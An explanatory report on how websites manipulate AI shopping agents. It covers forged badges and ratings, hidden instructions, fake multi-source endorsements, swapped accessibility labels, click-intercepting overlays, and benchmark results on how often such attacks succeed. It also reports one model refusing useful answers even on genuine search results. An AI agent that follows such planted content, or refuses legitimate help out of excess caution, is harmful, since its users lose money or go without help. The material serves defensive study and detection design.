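By 2019, many businesses were adding star ratings of themselves to their own home pages. Google (2019) called such reviews "self-serving" and stopped showing stars for them where the markup described a local business or an organisation. It also limited all review stars to 17 schema.org types. Google said the changes were mainly meant to make the stars more helpful, but also addressed some misleading uses that site owners had reported. It did not issue manual actions for self-serving reviews alone.

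The rule is much easier to apply because it depends on who controls the review, not on whether the review is true. But it treats honest and dishonest firms alike. A plumber with 300 genuine reviews lost her stars even if an independent company collected the reviews and displayed them on her site through a widget, because Google counted embedding the widget as control. Sites that gather reviews of other businesses kept their stars, so the plumber now depends more on those sites.

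The restriction also left a large gap because it didn't cover products. Tarn Home could no longer show stars for itself as a company, but it could still show them for the kettle it sells. Google relies on other rules for products. It bans reviews written by the seller, and its *Latest documentation updates* list a July 2026 guideline on fake reviews and reviews whose writers received undisclosed incentives.

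### Withdrawals for other reasons

Google has also withdrawn several types of rich result, but its explanations don't support counting these withdrawals as further responses to abuse.

| Date | Change | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | FAQ results only for well-known government and health sites; how-to results only on desktop computers | A "cleaner and more consistent" search experience |
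| September 2023 | No more how-to results on desktop computers either | Simpler results |
| June 2025 | Plan to end seven types, including fact checks and vehicle listings | Little used, and no longer of much extra value to users |
| November 2025 | Plan to end practice problems and datasets | A simpler results page |
| May 2026 | No more FAQ results for any site | None |

Google explained its 2023 decisions in *Changes to HowTo and FAQ rich results* (2023) and a later update to the same post, and it also gave reasons for those of June 2025 (Google, 2025). Search Engine Journal's *Google Drops FAQ Rich Results From Search* notes that Google didn't explain the final step for FAQs. Abuse may have influenced some of these decisions, but Google hasn't said so.

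The withdrawals also had drawbacks. Fact-checkers had spent ten years tagging their articles with ClaimReview, structured data that lets search engines and apps find fact checks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that Google's decision to withdraw support for ClaimReview would make reliable information harder to find.

Google told site owners in 2023 that they didn't need to remove FAQ markup, because unused structured data does no harm in Search. Many pages probably still contain it, and an agent that reads raw HTML will still receive it. This is a practical problem for agents because Google has less reason to police markup that it no longer displays.

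### Google's policy on manipulating AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam, and described the change as a clarification. Gizmodo's *Google's spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI* reported that the definition had not mentioned AI before. Sites that break the spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results, which is a harsher penalty than losing their stars.

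Several of the banned techniques also work on agents. The policies prohibit white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen and fully transparent text when the sole purpose is to manipulate search engines. Unit 42 found all three on a scam page aimed at an AI advert checker. Google exempts text that only screen readers can access if the author means it to help the people who use them. This protects honest accessibility work, but because the exemption depends on the author's intention, an ARIA label that calls a kettle "best-value" could pass as a helpful description, much as stuffed alt text once did.

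Google can apply these policies to its AI answers because the answers come from its search index. According to Google's guide to generative AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve pages through the normal ranking systems and rely on the same spam-blocking systems. The guide also says that these features don't require structured data and that no special schema.org markup will help. This removes much of the incentive to forge markup for Google's AI answers, but a false claim in a page's ordinary text can still reach them if the page ranks well.

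None of this protects an agent that opens a page directly. The same guide's short passage on browser agents mentions no spam check. Search Engine Journal's *What Google's New AI Guide Actually Debunks. And What It Doesn't* warns marketers that a tactic that fails in Google Search may still work on AI agents.

### What a lone agent lacks

The history of search is an imperfect guide to agents because a search engine has more time, more evidence and more power over websites.

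| | Search engine | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pages it sees | Many sites, again and again, before anyone searches | A few pages, usually once, during a task |
| Time to judge a site | Months, if necessary | Seconds or minutes |
| Result of a mistake | The user sees a poor result and can go back | The agent may already have paid |
| Power over the site | Can cut off future visitors | Can refuse one sale |

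Google tells owners whose sites lost rankings after a spam update that their rankings may improve if its automated systems learn, over months, that the site complies with its spam policies. An agent buying a kettle can't watch Tarn Home for months before deciding whether to trust it.

The difference in power changes what pays. Suppose that a false rating earns a site g in extra profit, that someone catches the site with probability p, and that the site then loses L in future business. A site that cares only about money will lie if

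```
g > p × L
```

A search engine can impose a large loss, L, on a site it catches lying. An agent that visits once and keeps no record can impose almost none, so the site has reason to lie for nearly any gain, even if the agent notices half of the lies.

Agents have an advantage over early search engines such as AltaVista, which counted words, because language models can process the meaning of words. Few current models would take "London hotels London hotels" for a good description, and most would probably recognize that a coupon isn't an event. Most of the historical tricks would therefore probably fail today, but a plausible lie would still work, because a model can't tell from the page alone whether a kettle's true rating is 4.6 or 3.1.

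A lone agent can use three of the four responses. It can ignore signals it doesn't need and compare markup with the visible page. If it can tell who wrote a rating, it can also apply a version of the 2019 restriction by giving no weight to a company's rating of itself. It can't punish anyone, and without that threat the other three responses protect only its own user.

### Providers that could do a search engine's job

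A company that runs agents for millions of people could pool what they see. Suppose that one in every 100 customers whom a shop deceives reports it. A single agent then has a 1% chance of producing a report. Over n deceived customers, the chance of at least one report is

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^n
```

which reaches about 95% at 300 customers. The company could then warn its other agents, although on average about 100 people would have lost money by the time of the first report. Pooling works less well for lies that customers rarely discover. Someone who pays for free returns will notice, but a buyer with a mediocre kettle may never learn that its rating was false.

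Google is in the best position to keep a record of dishonest sites, since it already has the index, the spam systems and the reviewers. It could check a site's record before its own agent made a purchase there. OpenAI has narrower control, because it accepts product feeds only from approved partners and could remove one that lied. The threat of removal would deter only merchants who value sales through ChatGPT, and it wouldn't affect the other sites that OpenAI's browser agents visit. Anthropic's Chrome extension also works on pages across the web, but to build such a record, Anthropic would have to collect reports from its users' browsing, including pages that show their addresses and orders.

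A marketplace can partly police its own sellers. Larkfield knows which customers bought the kettle and what they wrote about it, and it can suspend Tarn Home. But it earns money from Tarn Home's sales, so it has a reason to be lenient.

Any company that took on this role would also have to deal with mistakes and appeals. Contradictory labels are so common on honest sites that automatic penalties would mostly hit careless developers. Google's experience in Europe suggests that even manual penalties can be contentious. Google has a policy against publishing third-party content on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. In August 2026, it stopped applying manual actions under this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area, and eligible sites there can take disputes to mediation.

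People who run open-source agents on their own computers have no company to pool reports for them. They could share lists of dishonest sites, as some bloggers did in the early 2000s with the domains that appeared in spam comments. Such a list covers only the sites that someone has already caught, and a scammer can move to a new domain for a few pounds. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also described spammers buying expired domains to benefit from the links that still pointed to them. An agent that relied on a domain's past record could be fooled in the same way.

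## Badges, ratings and trust seals

An agent that visits a shop once can't judge the seller's history for itself, so it has reason to rely on someone who can. Badges and ratings summarise such judgements. On Larkfield, "Overall Pick" should mean that the marketplace, which can see sales and returns, thinks well of the kettle. The 4.6 rating should sum up the experience of 212 buyers. A trust seal is a badge from an outside certifier about a whole site's practices, such as its handling of customers' data.

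Forging one of these marks pays only if agents reward it, and several research groups have measured how much they do.

### Random badges in a mock shop

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request from a user with no particular requirements, and puts one product in the basket. In every trial, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and review counts. They also put a "Sponsored" badge on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a low-stock notice on yet another. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices in August 2025.

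The badges were assigned at random, so the badged products were no better than the rest on average. If the agents chose them more often, they did so because of the badge.

The researchers estimated the size of the effect with a conditional logit, a standard model in economics for choices from a list. It gives each product j a score U(j), and the product's chance of selection depends on how its score compares with the others on the page. Slightly simplified:

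```
U(j) = a(j) + b1 × badge(j) + b2 × ln(price(j)) + b3 × rating(j) + ...
P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))    over all eight products k
```

The constant a(j) covers whatever else makes a product appealing, such as its brand. The badge variable is 1 if the product has the badge and 0 otherwise.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" coefficient was 1.060. The badge therefore multiplies the product's exp(U) by exp(1.060), or about 2.886, and leaves the other seven products as they were. If the product had a 10% chance of selection without the badge, its new chance is

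```
(0.10 × 2.886) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 2.886) = 0.2886 / 1.1886 ≈ 24.3%
```

Sampling error alone puts this figure somewhere between about 22% and 27%. The table gives the results for all three models.

| Product with a 10% chance at the start | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
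| Chance with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels out "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price cut that makes up for "Sponsored" | 8% | 14% | 11% |

The notice about low stock had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and put Gemini 2.5 Flash off slightly.

The price figures show how far the price could rise before the product's score fell back to its level without the badge. With Claude's price coefficient of −1.623, the answer is exp(1.060 / 1.623), or about 1.92 times the original price. With the badge, Tarn Home could charge £65 for its £34 kettle and sell as many to Claude-based agents as before. This is an extrapolation, because the shop's random price changes were mostly within about 30% either way and the agents rarely saw a product at nearly double its usual price. The safer conclusion is that the badge outweighed any ordinary difference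 in price.

Besbes and colleagues placed the badges themselves, through the shop's own template, and the agents had no way to check them. The experiment therefore measures how much a forger gains once an agent has accepted a forged badge. If Claude accepts a forged badge in a share s of cases, the forger gains about s × 14 percentage points on a product that started at 10%, but the experiment did not measure s. Nor does it show that the agents were gullible, because a platform's badge is real evidence of quality on an honest marketplace, and a sensible human shopper would give it some weight too.

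### The badge as a field in a list

The researchers repeated the test without pictures. The agent received the eight products as a JSON list, much like a shopping feed, with the badge as a true-or-false field called `overall_pick`. The badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" cut the same 10% chance to 5.4%, 1.8% and 8.9% respectively, although the Gemini result could be noise.

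Part of the increase may reflect more consistent choices, because the models also responded more strongly to prices and ratings in the list. But the badge's effect grew more than the effect of price. By the same calculation, the badge now offset a price rise of about 168% for Claude, 178% for GPT-4.1 and 253% for Gemini. A model can easily overlook a small label in a screenshot, but a list gives it every field in plain text.

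Only Larkfield should be able to set the badge field in a list it compiles. If an agent takes the list from a seller's own site, the seller can forge the badge by changing "false" to "true".

### When the user asks for a low price

Besbes and colleagues also tried adding to the prompt that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how "Overall Pick" then affected a product that started at 10%. The figures for the price-sensitive user are calculated from the published coefficients.

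| Format and request | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, no preference | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Screenshot, price-sensitive user | 9.9% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| JSON list, no preference | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| JSON list, price-sensitive user | 14.2% | 11.1% | 22.1% |

The price instruction explains only part of the drop in the badge's coefficient. In the same prompt, the researchers told the agent to ignore each product's position and to consider only titles, prices, ratings, reviews and "perhaps tags", which already plays down the badges. When they removed the sentence about price, the badge's coefficient in the JSON list fell roughly half as far as with the full prompt.

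Ratings also counted for much less with the price-sensitive user. In the screenshots, Claude's rating coefficient fell from 4.9 to 2.1 and Gemini's from 5.7 to 1.5. An agent shopping for such a user is less likely to be fooled by a forged badge, but more likely to choose a bad kettle because it is cheap. Not every model follows such an instruction closely. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price when choosing among sellers on Amazon raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4% to only 70%.

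### Tests on newer models and other wording

The models tested in the mock shop are now more than a year old. Later studies have tested newer models on related questions, but none of those described here repeats the "Overall Pick" test, so the size of that effect on the strongest current models is an open question.

The penalty for advertising has persisted through at least one change of model generation. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools with different descriptions. Adding a "Sponsored" label to a sales-heavy listing reduced how often it was chosen by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 27 for GPT-5.4-nano and 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the label, the same kind of sales text made all three models more likely to choose a listing. The models gave no extra weight to checkable claims, so a seller gains nothing by making claims specific enough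 to be proved false.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether false claims of popularity make an agent choose a worse product. Their shopping test had 200 cases with a handful of options each. One product met all the user's requirements, and the others each missed one. The researchers added a sales claim, such as "Sold more than 10k+ items in last month", to one of the inferior products. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.5%, and GPT-4o's from 86.0% to 66.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any false claim varied between 72% and 94% across the shopping tests, so the exact size of its fall is uncertain, but all four large models lost at least 18 points. It matters that the options were close in quality, because in a similar test on job applicants, GPT-4o was no longer misled by such additions once the best candidate was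 clearly better than the rest.

Warnings helped some models but not others. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to watch for bias and put quality first, its loss from false sales claims shrank from 19.5 points to 8.5. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning in the system prompt cut the effect of sales text by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but produced no useful reduction for the two GPT models.

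Wording makes a large difference to what a claim is worth. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In their notation, slightly simplified, the sentence's price-equivalent is

```
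PE = the smallest premium g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2
```

where S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still picks the product at a premium of g. They alternated which product had the sentence and which came first, since models often favour one position. The full study ran to 113,472 trials, mostly on older models, with GPT-4o as the main one.

| Sentence added to a pair of headphones | Premium, GPT-4o | Premium, Claude Sonnet |
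|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% |

Several of these sentences won nearly every trial with GPT-4o at equal prices, so only the price test showed which were stronger. A bigger lie was worth much more than a modest one, which is a problem because both cost the seller the same. The models did give more weight to claims that suited the product. The sentence about audio experts was worth only about 2% on a coffee machine, while an equivalent sentence with a suitable kind of expert was worth about 22%. Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, ignored most of the sentences but accepted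 a 15.4% premium for the strongest sales claim.

These premiums are far below the 65% to 138% for "Overall Pick" in the mock shop. Agents may trust a platform's badge much more than a seller's boast, but the two experiments can't establish that. Buecheler and colleagues used products that matched in every other respect, so even a small price difference was a good reason to switch. The eight products in the mock shop differed in many ways, so agents had more than price to weigh against the badge.

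### Agents compared with people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human shoppers. Its system, ABxLab, alters a web page before the agent receives it, much as a browser extension could. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the basket. In two-thirds of the basic set-ups, ABxLab added a line of text under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a false claim that the review site Wirecutter had named it a top pick.

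The researchers used 50 product pairs and ten such lines, and ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the chance of selection.

| | Higher rating | Added line | Added line, with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
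| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. For most models, the evidence is strong for ratings but weaker for the added lines. People saw only pairs with their ordinary prices and ratings, and under those conditions eight of the 17 models reacted more strongly to the added lines than people did and nine reacted less. There are no human results to compare with the much larger figures in the last column. The sample of 30 people is also small, and most of their response came from the Wirecutter line.

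In the last two columns, GPT-5 relied mainly on ratings when they differed and turned to the added line when they didn't. This suggests that sellers gain most from a false badge when their kettle is about as good and as cheap as its rivals, and that a seller whose kettle has a visibly poor rating would gain more by forging the rating.

Of the ten lines, the Wirecutter claim had the largest effect on agents. It is also the easiest kind to forge convincingly, because it names a real issuer that does recommend products. In a further test on six models, the researchers told the agent that its user didn't trust expert recommendations, and the effect of endorsements almost disappeared. When they said the user valued them highly, the agents followed the endorsement almost every time. A user who asks for "whatever the experts recommend" may therefore make an agent easier to fool with a forged endorsement.

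### False endorsements in search results

A forger with several websites can also make one claim appear to have several independent supporters. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this on 13 models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026). They wrote 44 questions in which a user wanted a product or service related to health, finance, law or consumer technology. In each attack, they replaced up to three of about ten real search results with pages promoting a chosen brand. The attack succeeded if the agent's answer recommended that brand. Each question was run once with each of six kinds of attack and once with no attack, for a total of 308 cases per model.

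| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in hidden text | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False facts in hidden text | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false summary in the search listing | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

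Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model, with an overall attack success rate of 31.4%. None of the 264 attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the true success rate of attacks like these on that model is probably below about 1%. Both models were released in 2026 or shortly before, so newer models aren't necessarily resistant.

The hidden instructions almost always failed, as they did against GPT-5.2 in Choi and colleagues' tests. False evidence succeeded more often, probably because it contains no instruction for the model to refuse. On Gemini 3 Flash, the number of apparently separate sources mattered most. The "independent agreement" attack succeeded in 39% of trials with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three, and an attacker who can afford one website can usually afford two more. Neither repeating a single institutional page up to three times nor moving the pages up or down the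 list made much difference.

The study's success rates apply only when the attacker's pages have already reached the first page of results, which the search engine's spam systems might prevent. The rates can also miss smaller effects. When the chain of citations failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the brand in 15% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, although a second model agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

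A defensive prompt that told agents to examine sources and cross-check claims cut the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with its default settings raised the success rate of the page that posed as an institution by 31.8 percentage points.

Even a strong result in one setting may not carry over to another. The attacks above succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini only 0.8% of the time. But when the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw and planted three pages praising an add-on that didn't exist, the model recommended the fake add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. An agent can avoid forged endorsements by trusting none, but then it can't use honest ones either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake add-on in all ten cases, but it also gave no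 useful answer in any of ten cases with genuine search results, and in eight of those it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether.

### Ways to get a badge dishonestly

The easiest way to forge a badge is to copy it onto a page that the forger controls. Tarn Home can show the "Overall Pick" image on its own website with matching alt text, and repeat the words in a paragraph and in the JSON-LD, so that agents find the badge however they read the page. Larkfield is not involved and may never find out. The agent could detect the forgery by asking Larkfield, but not from the page alone.

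On Larkfield's own site, a seller can imitate a badge in the text it supplies, even though it can't add one to the template. The accessibility tree makes this easy because a link's name there can combine the badge and the title. If Tarn Home has no badge but calls its product "Overall Pick Tarn K2 kettle, 1.7 litres", the link gets the same name as it would with the real badge. Larkfield could ban the badge's name from titles, but sellers would soon try "Top Pick Overall" or "Editors' Choice", and some of those phrases have honest uses.

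Because agents penalise advertising, removing a badge can also be profitable. An advertiser that publishes its own list of "recommended kettles" can leave out the word "Sponsored". On a marketplace, the platform adds that label and earns money from the adverts. If agents avoid sponsored products, the platform has a reason to make the label harder for them to find, for example by displaying it as an image without alt text, which human visitors would still see.

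The third method produces a real badge. Suppose Larkfield automatically awards "Overall Pick" to products with high ratings and good sales. Tarn Home can then pay people to buy and review the kettle, and Larkfield's software will award it the badge. Any check that the badge is genuine will succeed, and so will any check that the rating matches Larkfield's records.

The number of reviews involved can be small. Suppose Tarn Home bought 42 of the kettle's 212 reviews, all five-star, by refunding the price. Without them, the kettle would average 4.5 from 170 reviews instead of 4.6 from 212. If the mock shop's coefficients for GPT-4.1 hold here, the higher rating and the extra reviews together raise a 10% chance of selection to about 23%, slightly more than the "Overall Pick" badge does. The refunds cost Tarn Home £1,428, and it may get the badge too.

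The economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews through private Facebook groups (*The Market for Fake Reviews*, 2022). Ratings and review counts rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor. These later reviews can expose the deception, but they don't help an agent that buys while ratings are inflated. Since October 2024, a US rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews and allowed the Federal Trade Commission to seek fines, but it doesn't help an agent tell which reviews are fake.

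### Seals that were real but misleading

A badge can mislead because fake reviews corrupt the evidence behind it or because its issuer doesn't check much. The best-known example of weak checking is the privacy seal that TRUSTe began issuing in the 1990s. Websites paid TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and displayed its seal to reassure visitors.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with other popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and unwanted software. He found that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without one. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who preferred sites with the seal would have encountered untrustworthy ones more than twice as often.

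Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Customers already trust a well-known shop, so it gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot and will pay for one if the requirements are easy to meet. If the issuer doesn't turn such sites away, they can end up over-represented among its customers. BBBOnline's stricter seal did not show the same problem, so the fault lay in weak standards rather than in certification itself. The ratings also measured spam and unwanted software, while the seal concerned privacy policies. Visitors may well have read the seal as a broader promise than TRUSTe was making, and a language model could make the same mistake.

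TRUSTe also failed to do some of the annual reviews it had promised. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and 2013, despite claiming to recertify every company each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement announced in November 2014. While reviews were being skipped, a visitor who asked TRUSTe whether a site's seal was valid could have been correctly told that it was, even though nobody had reviewed the site for more than a year.

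The blue tick on Twitter, now X, changed meaning while keeping almost the same look. Until 2022, Twitter gave it to notable people and organisations after confirming that the account was theirs. In November 2022, under its new owner Elon Musk, the company began selling the tick for $8 a month without checking the buyer's identity. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter paused sales, resumed them in December with more safeguards, and began removing the old ticks in April 2023.

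On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission found that X deceived users by letting anyone pay for a "verified" tick without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.

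Language models may be especially prone to relying on a badge's outdated meaning. They learn what badges mean from text written over many years, and much of that text describes X's tick as proof of identity. An agent could recognise the tick, confirm that X had issued it, and still rely on an identity check that X had stopped making.

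## Comparing the markup with the visible page

A forger who changes only the markup leaves the visible page as it was, so the two contradict each other. An agent can detect this from the page alone, for example when a button that reads "Cancel" has the accessibility label "Save". A badge can depend on facts that aren't on the page, such as whether X still checks who buys its blue tick.

### How the comparison works

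The agent's software can look for contradictions in five steps:

1. Open the page in a browser, let its scripts finish and take a screenshot of the whole page.
2. Read the words in the screenshot and record where each one is.
3. Look up each element's position and compare its accessible name with the words there.
4. Compare the price, rating and other values in the JSON-LD with those on the screen.
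5. List any text that is in the DOM but not in the screenshot, and any text in the screenshot that the accessibility tree leaves out.

The second step uses the picture because the browser counts white text on a white background as displayed.

On Larkfield's address form with the swapped labels, the comparison gives this:

| Reference | Name in the tree | Words at that position |
|---|---|---|
| `ref_7` | Save | Cancel |
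| `ref_8` | Cancel | Save |

The positions matter because an agent that only checked whether the word "Save" was somewhere on the screen would find it and press the wrong button. The comparison doesn't show which name is right, but the visible word is more likely to be, because sighted customers would soon complain about a Save button that threw away their changes. The agent can therefore click `ref_8` and reopen the form to confirm that the new address is there. If the button made a payment, the agent should ask the user first. In Merj's test, this comparison would have exposed the false labels before the agent's first click.

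Suppose Tarn Home's own website displays the kettle at £34.00 but gives a price of 29.00 in its JSON-LD, so that agents searching for cheap kettles shortlist it. The agent converts both prices to the same format and confirms that they refer to the same kettle. It looks for an innocent explanation for the difference. A JSON-LD price of 28.33 could be £34.00 without 20% VAT, but 29.00 doesn't match that figure. The agent should use £34.00 when it compares the kettle with its rivals, and check the total again at the checkout.

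A page can change between the comparison and the click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this delay, carried out by someone who can already run code in the user's session. One second after the agent's screenshot, the attacker activated a transparent layer over a checkout page to intercept the click. Screenshots from before and after were identical, so to detect the layer, the agent's software would have to query the browser for the element under the pointer at the moment of the click.

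A model given both the markup and the visible page may not compare them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with the accessibility tree alone and with a screenshot as well. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both. The test showed no benefit from adding the screenshot, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. Ordinary code is better suited to the comparison, because planted text can't make it skip a step.

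### What it catches and what it misses

| Forgery | Does the comparison expose it? |
|---|---|
| The label "Save" on a button that reads "Cancel" | Yes |
| A rating of 4.9 in the JSON-LD and 3.1 on the page | Yes |
| Instructions in transparent or off-screen text | Yes, as text missing from the screen |
| "Returns cost £6" with `aria-hidden="true"` | Yes, as text missing from the tree |
| A rating of 4.9 in the JSON-LD and on the page | No |
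| A copied "Overall Pick" image with matching alt text | No |
| A button named "No thanks" in both views that adds a warranty | No |

A seller can defeat the comparison by repeating the lie everywhere, as with Google's rule that markup must match visible content.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a check of this kind in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their agent writes its whole plan before it sees the screen, so planted instructions can't add a step. A second model then finds the buttons that the plan mentions, and a fake button can still divert a step at that stage. The researchers put fake cookie notices inside advertising banners, because nearly every browsing plan includes a step for closing such notices. A checker based on Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for signs that the proposed click didn't match the DOM.

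The checker flagged 6 of 10 attacks in standard Google banners, where the DOM still marked the region as an advertisement. It also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, counting up to five attempts at each. Three of the four were among the eight Chrome tasks, where the checker mistook genuine cookie notices for fakes. The check failed on another type of banner, which lets advertisers write their own HTML, because the fake notice also looked like a cookie notice in the DOM. When Foerster and colleagues added GPT-5 to examine the screenshot, the combined check flagged 5 of 10 attacks in these banners.

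These samples are small, so the rates are rough, but the extra cost is clearer. The DOM check raised the cost of the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $11.57, and both checks together raised it to $18.37. Comparing a button's name with the words on it is a much narrower task, which should be cheaper and produce fewer mistakes because the software doesn't have to judge whether a cookie notice is genuine.

### Honest mismatches

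Even the narrow comparison will find many differences on honest pages. Vardanyan attributes gaps in accessibility markup to developers who didn't do the extra work, and many other differences are meant to help people.

| On the screen | In the markup | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| × | "Close" | An icon needs a name |
| "Add to basket", twenty times | "Add Tarn K2 kettle to basket" | Each button needs a different name |
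| Nothing | "Skip to main content" | A shortcut for people who use a keyboard or screen reader |
| "Returns", with the details folded away | "Free returns within 14 days" | The text appears after a click |
| A decorative star | Nothing | The star would only add noise |
| £34.00 | 36.00 in the JSON-LD | The developer forgot to update a price |

Software can ignore most of these differences if it separates additions from contradictions. The label "Close" adds a name where the screen has no words, and the longer basket label keeps the meaning of the visible one. The label "Save" on a Cancel button contradicts the visible text. This rule can miss a false label on an icon, because there are no visible words to contradict. Old prices and labels copied from another button will still trigger alarms, and this will happen often because labelling errors are common.

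### Why most alarms would be false

Khodayari and colleagues' search found planted instructions on about eight pages per million. Suppose that a checker detects 90% of such pages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If p is the share of pages with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

```
share of alarms that are real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))
                              = 0.0000072 / 0.0100071
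                              ≈ 0.0007
```

In a million pages, the checker would raise about 7 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real, so users would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 7 pages per million.

The figure of eight per million covers only planted instructions. False prices, ratings and labels could be far more common. If one page in 1,000 had a deliberate contradiction, about one alarm in 12 would be real. But a 1% false alarm rate is optimistic for a checker that examines every label on a page.

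The agent could instead run the check only before consequential clicks, such as those that spend money, delete something or send personal data. The table is based on one such click per 50 pages. In the last column, half of all attacks target those clicks.

| | Every page | Consequential clicks, attacks spread evenly | Consequential clicks, half the attacks aimed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
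| Attacks among them | 8 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Real alarms | 7.2 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,390 | 1 in 1,390 | 1 in 57 |

Checking less often reduces the number of interruptions. An agent that opens 50 pages per purchase would raise a false alarm on about every second purchase if it checked every page, but on only about one in 100 if it checked just before paying. Checking less often doesn't by itself make an alarm more likely to be real, as the middle column shows. The share of alarms that are real rises only if attackers concentrate on the clicks that matter, which seems likely but which the prevalence study didn't measure.

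The user may be answering a question at that point anyway. Google's *Chrome Security* describes user confirmations for critical steps in Chrome's agent, along with a separate model that vets the agent's actions. Such a confirmation could include a warning that the button's label and visible text disagree. But if the check waits until then, a false rating may already have determined which kettle the agent chose. The final check should therefore cover the rating and price that led to the choice, as well as the button.

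### Reading only the screenshot

Some developers might prefer to give their agents only screenshots, because hidden markup can't mislead an agent that never receives it. This removes false ARIA labels, off-screen text and forged JSON-LD. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting such agents, describes two kinds of attack that remain: instructions in the visible page and small changes to its pixels.

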